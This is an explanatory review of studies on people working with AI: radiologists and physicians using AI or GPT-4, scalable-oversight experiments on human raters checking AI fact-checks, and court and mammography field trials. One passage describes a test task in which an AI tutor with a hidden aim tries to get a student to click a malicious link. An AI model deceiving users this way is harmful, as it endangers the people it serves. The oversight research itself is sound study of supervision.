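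Choosing cases by difficulty can also distort the AI's accuracy, because scans that are hard for people may be hard for software too. Jeong and colleagues guarded against this by sampling cases so that the AI performed about as well on them as on the whole group.

Two-thirds of the patients in the reader study had strokes, which left few chances for false alarms, so the study understates the problem they cause. The AI marked a stroke in 48% of the patients who didn't have one, and the readers accepted between 9.5% and 26% of these false marks. Among 1,000 emergency patients, 100 of whom have had a stroke, the AI could help radiologists as good as the ones at this hospital find about one more stroke. If they accepted false marks as rarely as the most sceptical readers did, they would also raise about 41 new false alarms. Experienced radiologists who know the patient's symptoms might accept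 fewer, but we can't tell from the study whether they would.

### Do less experienced doctors gain more?

Researchers often report that AI helps junior doctors most. The best direct evidence is *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 readers, from newly qualified radiographers to radiologists, looked for collapsed lungs on 125 X-rays. With AI, the junior radiographers' AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.837, and the radiologists' from 0.908 to 0.933.

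Ho and colleagues directly tested whether AI helped junior readers more than senior readers, rather than comparing the two groups' p-values. In their model, AI multiplied junior readers' odds of a right answer by about 2.1 and senior readers' by about 1.4 (p = 0.03 for the difference). Because the model compares odds, the difference isn't just a result of senior readers having fewer percentage points to gain. But the model accounted only for correlation between different readers' answers on the same X-ray, not between one reader's answers on different X-rays. With nine readers in each group, the p-value is probably too low.

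Other studies don't show the same pattern. In the haemorrhage trial, errors fell by a similar proportion in all three groups. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, junior radiologists gained 20 points on the study's scoring scale, intermediate radiologists 25 and senior radiologists 17. In the stroke study, the neuroradiologist's sensitivity rose from 62.9% to 94.7%, a larger gain than any trainee's.

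Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. AI raised junior readers' sensitivity by 17.4 points in three studies, and senior readers' by 11 points in the only study that reported it. Singh and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that juniors gain more. One of the studies classed a reader with five years' experience as junior, but the study of senior readers classed five years as senior. The pooled confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the papers lacked the detail needed to account for repeated readings by the same doctors.

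The largest test of whether experience predicts benefit from AI assistance is *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 140 radiologists who gave probabilities for 15 findings on chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. A radiologist's unaided error did not predict benefit either, after Yu and colleagues corrected for a statistical artefact that affects many studies of this question.

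Because of regression to the mean, sorting readers by their unaided scores can make AI seem to help weak readers and hurt strong ones even when it has no effect. Suppose a large group of radiologists, all exactly 95% accurate, each read 100 scans alone and then 100 scans with a useless AI. By luck, about a quarter of them make seven or more errors in the first session, averaging eight. In the second session they average five, like everyone else, so the AI seems to have raised their accuracy by three percentage points. Roughly another quarter make three or fewer errors in the first session. They average 2.4 errors alone and five with the AI, so the AI seems to have harmed them.

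If an AI changes everyone's accuracy by the same amount, the expected slope of the measured gain against the measured baseline is

slope = −(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in baseline scores that comes from real differences in skill. If readers are about 95% accurate and judge 100 scans each, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, the reliability is only 0.17. For each point a reader scores below average at baseline, the expected gain on a second test is then 0.83 points, even if the AI has no effect. The problem is worst when accuracy is close to 100%, because real differences between readers are small.

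Researchers can avoid this illusion by measuring each reader's baseline on one set of cases and the gain on another, which Yu and colleagues call split sampling. When they used the same cases for both, radiologists with larger unaided errors appeared to gain significantly more (p < 0.001), but the relationship was no longer significant with separate cases. Yun and colleagues avoided the illusion by sorting readers by job title, which doesn't depend on luck in the first session. The neuroradiologist's large gain in the stroke study is harder to interpret because that reader also had the lowest unaided sensitivity.

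*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a newer analysis of the same experiment, gives some renewed support to the idea that weaker readers gain more. It included 227 radiologists and calculated each one's baseline excluding the case being analyzed. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy tended to gain more, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

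The relationship became clearer when Martin also accounted for calibration, or how closely a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.7 points less than equally well-calibrated peers (p = 0.005), and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.5 points more than equally accurate peers (p = 0.026). Accurate radiologists may gain less because they have fewer errors left to correct, and good calibration may help radiologists use the AI. The link with accuracy was weaker and not significant in a subset of 140 radiologists chosen to resemble the group that Yu and colleagues studied, so it needs testing in new data.

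### When gains and losses cancel

The radiologists in both analyses took part in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The experiment varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The history improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

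A ceiling effect is a poor explanation for this null result. By Martin's measure, the radiologists disagreed with the expert panel on about one judgement in ten, so they had room to improve, and the experiment was large for a reader study. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better with the AI when its prediction was confident and worse when it was uncertain, and these effects offset each other in the average.

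Yu and colleagues found a similar difference between accurate and inaccurate AI predictions. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI's own error was below 20, its help reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. When the AI's error was above 80, which was rare, its help increased their errors by 17 points.

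Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had already seen on the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist using the AI.

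That conclusion may not apply to other tools. The radiologists in this experiment saw only a probability for each finding. The AI in the haemorrhage trial also marked the location of the suspected bleeding, which lets a doctor check whether the AI is right. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains their different results.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Chatbots based on large language models work differently, because the doctor has to decide what to ask. Siepmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 to six trainee radiologists reading 40 difficult imaging studies. The correct diagnosis was among the trainees' top three suggestions in 75.4% of readings without GPT-4 and 78.3% with it, but the difference was not significant. After consulting GPT-4, the trainees corrected 12 readings and introduced errors in 4. But their confidence rose significantly. False information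 appeared in 7.4% of GPT-4's responses.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of this kind, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the physicians were fully qualified and 24 were in training, and each had an hour for up to six cases. Expert graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

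The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers ran it alone. Neither near-perfect unaided scores nor a weak AI explains why GPT-4 didn't clearly improve the physicians' scores.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 made no difference. Judging by the interval's width, the trial had 80% power only to detect a gain of about 8.6 points or more. At the top of the interval, physicians would have gained 8 points, half of the 16 points by which GPT-4 alone outscored the group without it.

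Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or rejected correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations. Each problem would need a different remedy, since training physicians to write better prompts would do little to stop them from rejecting correct suggestions.

In response to the finding that physicians with a language model did worse than the model alone, other researchers built a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial of this version.

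A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases and asked what to do next for the patient, which often has no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those with only their usual sources. This is consistent with the diagnosis trial, whose interval of −4 to 8 includes a gain of six points. GPT-4 may help more with treatment decisions than with diagnosis, or it may help equally with both and the smaller diagnosis trial may have missed it.

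## Experiments on people who check AI output

AI developers pay people to judge their models' answers, and they use those judgements to train the next version. If the judges can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one, training rewards plausible falsehoods. Judging gets harder as the models' knowledge exceeds the judges', so developers want to give the judges an AI assistant. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight".

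### An early design and the people it left out

In 2022 no AI was better than people at most tasks, which made it hard to study how people could check an AI more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task on which the AI does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then work with the AI, and the experts only score the results at the end. A method that brings non-experts up to the experts' standard might still work later, when no expert is good enough to check the AI.

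Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and a different 100 alone.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
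|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Both tasks showed synergy. However, Bowman and colleagues left one person from each group out of the figures. These two had scored 84% and 89% without the AI, and sandwiching requires people who lack something the AI can supply. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails. Because they were the only two participants with a high baseline, the experiment can't show whether the AI helps such people.

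Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the chat transcripts and found that people who answered an exam question correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from a simple strategy of answering unaided when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's answer. The transcripts alone can't prove this, because hard questions would lead to longer chats whatever strategy people used.

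A rough calculation supports the idea. Suppose people know some answers and guess among four options on the rest. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they took the AI's answer on the other questions, and the AI was right 57.2% of the time (its overall score with plain prompting), they would score 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%. For the timed reading, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues also found no link there between the length of a chat and its result.

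The strategy lets people catch the AI's mistakes only while they have information the AI lacks.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide who judges

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the answer key. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and didn't select them for skill at checking facts.

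The assistant was a Gemini model trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence. This confidence tracked the AI's accuracy fairly well.

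They then used this confidence to decide who should judge each sentence. If it was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood. If not, people decided. The benefit of such routing is

gain over AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The rule sent 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3%. Using the human vote for these sentences therefore raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% (p = 0.012).

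The human ratings helped even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of all the sentences. Jain and colleagues give the majority vote's accuracy as 80.6% in their main text and 84.7% in an appendix, both below the AI's 87.7%. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably makes the gain look somewhat bigger than it would be on new sentences.

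### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

Routing sends people the sentences on which the AI is least reliable, and the AI is less accurate on those sentences than the people it is supposed to help.

Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the quotations the AI had selected, a display the researchers call "evidence". Six groups saw combinations that included the AI's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate.

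On the 280 low-confidence sentences, only the evidence display significantly beat working unaided (p = 0.023). Its users were right 73.3% of the time, about six points above the unaided baseline of 67.3%. That baseline comes from the statistical appendix and fits the breakdown below, although a caption gives it as 69.3%.

| Display | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
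| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The display with reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy, compared with working unaided, by about 15 points on sentences the AI got right and lowered it by about 16 points on sentences it got wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled because the AI was right on three in five of these sentences. Quotations without a verdict helped on the sentences the AI got right and did no detectable harm on the ones it got wrong.

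The debate display did neither, and its users scored 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group. They may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other display. All the displays made people slower.

The evidence for the winning display is weaker than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the baseline and report no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low could be as high as 19%. Judging by the standard error, each comparison had 80% power only to detect a gain of about eight points or more. With so little power, the winning display's six-point gain is probably an overestimate, and the null results for the other displays don't show that they were useless.

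Jain and colleagues also repeated the comparison with new raters, who could double their pay by getting at least 80% right. This time people with evidence scored 72.4% and unaided people scored 68.9% (p = 0.348). The new estimate is smaller but compatible with both the original benefit and no benefit.

### When the raters got better

The researchers later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences.

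Evidence no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.647). The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). That result would remain significant after correcting for the three displays in this wave. Jain and colleagues conclude that the value of assistance is a "moving target", because help that suits beginners may be useless or harmful once they improve.

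This is a reasonable reading, but the data don't establish that evidence stopped helping. The p-value of 0.647 comes from majority votes on sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 70%. The 95% interval for the effect on the odds of a correct answer runs from a 24% reduction to a 56% increase. The original effect, measured on individual ratings with the 62% threshold, was a 36% increase, within that interval. A rough test of whether the two effects differ gives a p-value of about 0.33. The evidence that the fullest display harms practised raters is stronger.

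It is also unclear why the raters improved. They may have gotten better with practice, and some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Weaker raters may also have dropped out, since the researchers compared whole groups at different times instead of following the same people.

The raters may also have been trying harder in the later wave. They judged 13.0 sentences per hour, down from 25.2 in the first wave, though the later figure includes raters with AI assistance, which slows people down. Raters in the later wave could also join more than one group, so some of the "unaided" raters may have learned how to search from seeing the AI do it. This would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

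These problems matter most for the study's best-known result, a combined accuracy of 91.3%. It comes from an intermediate wave, in which people judged the low-confidence sentences with the evidence display and the AI judged the rest. Jain and colleagues compare it with the 89.3% achieved with unaided people in the first wave, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). But the intermediate wave was open to people who had already taken part, so its raters had more practice as well as the evidence display.

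| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Ratings per sentence, on average | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI | none | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first wave | 5.5 | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, intermediate wave | up to 5.5 | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, later wave | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| People with evidence, later wave | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| People with the fullest display, later wave | 3.6 | 88.9% |

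The comparison is fairer in the later wave, because its groups worked at the same time and had the same number of ratings per sentence. In that wave, evidence added 0.2 percentage points, or about four of the 1,918 sentences.

The evidence may explain little of even the one-point lead of 91.3% over the later unaided raters. Individually, the intermediate raters with evidence were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 74.1% for the later unaided raters. That gap accounts for only about 0.15 points of combined accuracy. Much of the remaining lead probably comes from more votes per sentence, since a majority of five or six people is usually more reliable than a majority of three or four.

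A strict ceiling effect doesn't explain why the benefit faded, because the later raters still got about a quarter of the low-confidence sentences wrong. The answer key may be mistaken on some of those sentences, but such mistakes would have to be very common to leave no room for improvement.

As people's unaided accuracy rises, AI advice can become harmful well before they approach 100%. In the simple model of advice-taking by Berger and colleagues, whether advice helps depends on the person's odds of being right relative to the AI's. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences throughout. To benefit from its verdicts, someone who is right 67.3% of the time must accept good advice at least 1.3 times as often as bad advice. At 74.1%, the ratio rises to 1.9. People who kept responding to the AI in the same way could therefore have gone from gaining slightly to losing, just because their own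 accuracy improved.

### Routing on a wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which Jain also directed. It used 1,886 items from nine sources. The tasks included reading long stories, looking up facts, answering expert science questions, solving logic puzzles and spotting when an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and 420 people from Prolific gave the unaided answers.

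On one set of factual questions, the AI alone scored 98.3% and a majority vote of people scored 81.7%. Xu and colleagues left this task out of the tests of routing because even a perfect way of combining the two could have added only 1.7 points to the AI's score. The possible gain was small because the AI was already so accurate, though people still had plenty of room to improve.

The researchers set aside 40% of the remaining items to choose thresholds and tested on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule was right on 69.3%, or about four more items than the AI alone. Three of those four were questions that people could answer with a simple web search.

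A larger gain was possible, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. A rule that always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored nearly 78%. The rules Xu and colleagues tested couldn't identify those items, because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

In one of the deception tasks, participants had to spot an AI tutor with a hidden aim, such as getting a student to click a suspicious link. People scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%, but they made different mistakes. People tended to catch social manipulation, and the AI technical threats. Even so, the best rule for routing cases between them did not improve accuracy. Across the three deception tasks, the AI's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

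### A power analysis based on a larger effect

Before collecting data, Xu and colleagues used the effects that Jain and colleagues had found to simulate how many items they would need for 90% power. They would need 250 items to detect the difference between people alone and the AI alone, and 1,500 to detect the difference between the AI alone and the combination. A study large enough to show that an AI beats people can therefore be far too small to show whether people add anything to the AI.

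Xu and colleagues collected more than 1,500 items but tested routing on only 952, after dropping the factual questions and setting aside items for choosing thresholds. The effect they assumed was also too optimistic. It corresponded to a gain of 1.6 points, four times what they found, and came from a study that had chosen its threshold on its own test data.

They estimate that their power to detect a gain of 0.4 points was 5.4%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Even if the routing rule had gained four items and lost none, the exact McNemar test would have given a p-value of 0.125. The result is compatible with no benefit, so it does not establish a small one.

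### Two kinds of help for the hardest items

Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the items where the AI was least confident. The test set contained 122 of these items. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%.

The gain was 17.4 points on items the AI got right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points on items it got wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted a suggestion from it 61% of the time. But they were no less accurate on those items than unaided people, so the suggestions don't seem to have done net harm. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain (p ≈ 0.09, calculated from the published intervals).

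The other method divided each question into smaller ones, gave people the parts the AI was unsure about and had the AI assemble the final answer. It helped with questions that required several separate facts. On the deception tasks, every final answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The method divided this task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, with none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously.

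### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, on questions in law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on 75% of them.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. According to the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), they were right 55% of the time before consulting the AI. After chatting with GPT-3.5 they reached 69%, significantly less than the AI's own score (p = 0.003). People who also read the AI's arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the AI's score (p = 0.37). The AI improved people's accuracy, but they would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

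People had far more time in the main experiment, in which 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final estimate. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of questions they could research to check its answer.

The list didn't improve accuracy. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74% (p = 0.19). The researchers had planned for 90% power to detect an eight-point gain, but scores varied so little between people that the 95% interval runs only from a loss of about three points to a gain of about one. For people and questions like these, the list almost certainly had no sizeable benefit. Better suggestions might have helped more, since experts judged that only 39% of the suggested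 questions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant said they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes.

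Some of that rise in confidence may have been reasonable. If an AI is usually right and 20 minutes of searching turns up nothing against its answer, that answer becomes a little more likely to be true. People also moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, so they did learn something from their research. To isolate the bias, the experiment would have needed a large group who did the same research without knowing the AI's answer.

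The researchers also recruited ten people who worked without AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 and 6 in the main groups. Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored exactly 75%, which is probably why the scores of people who saw its answers were closer together. Two of the ten scored 50% and 58%. Another two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's answers. The researchers didn't assign these ten at random, so we can't conclude from their scores that the AI lowered its best users' scores. Testing that would require a randomized comparison with many more people who can score near 90% on their own.

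## Trials in courts and screening programmes

In a field trial, people use an AI tool in their ordinary work, where mistakes have real consequences, easy and hard cases appear in their usual proportions, and use can continue for months or years. Laboratory studies of doctors mostly lack these conditions.

Researchers running these trials can choose which cases come with advice, but they can't make anyone read it. Each case gets only one decision, so nobody can see what the same judge would have decided without the advice. A trial can therefore show the net change in errors, but not the correction and harm rates behind it.

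The right answer is often missing as well. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer refused an application that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

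### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to set cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) improved these decisions. The PSA adds up points for age and criminal history to rate the risks that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so the trial provides little evidence about newer kinds of AI.

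Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge saw the PSA only if a certain digit of the case number was even. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

They count a signature bond as a mistake if the person goes on to be rearrested. Cash bail is a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe. But random assignment still makes it possible to compare the two groups. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both, apart from chance. Each of them either gets a signature bond or gets cash bail needlessly. If the PSA raises the share who get a signature bond by two percentage points, it must also cut needless bail by two points. Therefore

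change in error rate = change in share given a signature bond and rearrested − change in share given a signature bond and not rearrested

The method requires that people behave the same way whether or not the judge saw the PSA, as long as the decision is the same. Imai's 2024 talk on the trial gives the counts for new arrests.

| | Without PSA (943 cases) | With PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, rearrested | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
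| Signature bond, not rearrested | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

With the PSA, mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.07 points and needless bail by 0.67, so the error rate fell by about 1.7 points. The 95% interval, calculated from these counts, runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change after adjusting for characteristics such as age and criminal record. A longer 2024 version of their paper reports no significant change for missed court dates or violent arrests either. By the same calculation, the error rate rose by 0.8 points for missed court dates (−6.6 to +8.1) and by 2.0 for violent arrests (−3.0 to +7.1).

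The counts for new arrests rule out an improvement of more than nine percentage points, but an improvement of five points, or 50 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, is still possible. The minimum detectable effect was about ten points. These data cannot establish Ben-Michael and colleagues' conclusion that the recommendations "do not improve" the judge's accuracy.

A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the result, because at least 22% of the judge's unaided decisions were mistakes. The figure could be as high as 48% if every cash bail decision was unnecessary. However, people's behaviour after an arrest may be too unpredictable for anyone to do much better.

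### A weak score and a judge who often ignored it

The judge took some notice of the PSA. Decisions matched its recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 76% when the judge had. In most disagreements, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

Following the PSA every time would probably have made decisions worse. No group in the trial had its cases decided by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its accuracy, but they found it would have set needless bail significantly more often than the judge did. They found the same for Llama 3, a language model given the same information. They prefer the judge to the PSA if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. Below that ratio, the data don't clearly favour either.

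The researchers also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help, and found them only among a small group of people with high scores and a warning for violence. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by an estimated one percentage point.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report on the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all people in the PSA group were rearrested, against 27% in the other group. If the trial had about 4,700 cases, as the 40% figure implies, the 95% interval extends roughly 2.5 percentage points either side of that difference. Griffin and colleagues say that the PSA "simply had no effect", but the interval is also consistent with a small effect.

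They suggest two explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have deterred very few people, since they estimate that the type of bond changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. The second explanation could account for the unchanged arrest rate but not the unchanged accuracy, because a judge could get better at predicting who will be rearrested on a signature bond even if bail deterred no one.

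### When the condition is rare

About 6% of the people in the court data were rearrested for a violent crime. By that measure, a judge who gave everyone a signature bond without assessing anybody would be right about 94% of the time.

Breast cancer screening is a more extreme case. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer.

| Invented reader | Cancers found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
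| Calls everyone healthy | 0 of 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Competent radiologist | 4 of 5 | 15 | 98.4% |
| Same radiologist with a helpful AI | 5 of 5 | 15 | 98.5% |

The reader who never finds a cancer gets the highest score, because there are 199 healthy women for every woman with cancer and false alarms have the largest effect on the total. Finding every cancer the radiologist would have missed adds only a tenth of a point.

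Screening trials report cancers and false alarms separately. They need many women because so few have cancer. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 cancers found per 1,000 women screened, with 80% power, takes about 86,000 women in each group.

The selective labels problem also arises in screening. Women whose scans look clear don't have biopsies, so nobody knows straight away whether the radiologist missed a cancer. Researchers wait to see who is diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These cases are called interval cancers. Some are tumours that the radiologist missed, and others grew after the scan.

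### Mammography with AI in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their scans read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, the AI's risk assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the radiologists also used the AI to look for suspicious areas. Because the trial compared two whole systems, it can't show how the same radiologist would read the same scan with and without AI.

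*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results after two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
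| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

About 15 in every 1,000 healthy women in each group got a false alarm. Overall accuracy was therefore about 98.3% in both groups, lower than it would have been if every woman had been called healthy.

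The increase in cancer detection was clear only in the full trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Interval cancers were the main outcome. The researchers decided in advance to call the AI system non-inferior if it led to at most 20% more of them. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system met this criterion. The trial didn't establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%.

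The trial showed non-inferiority either with some luck or because the AI system really is better. It had only about 175 interval cancers in total, and with that many it would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of showing non-inferiority if the two systems were equally good.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The AI system found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them still raises sensitivity, because every cancer detected at screening counts as a success. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have reached about 78%.

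Finding such cancers early may save lives, or it may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Some cancers of this kind may still grow too slowly to cause harm. If the AI system mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the same women at their next screening.

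Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres or spreading beyond the breast tissue (38 against 48). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### No worse, with less work

When two radiologists read without AI, there were already only 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so preventing all of them would help fewer than two women in 1,000. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for 80% power to detect a fall from 1.76 to 1.55.

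The saving in work was far larger and easier to measure. Standard reading takes at least 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, and the AI system saved nearly 900 of those readings. A screening programme short of radiologists has good reason to ask whether AI can save that work without missing more cancers, even if the programme cannot prove that AI will miss fewer.

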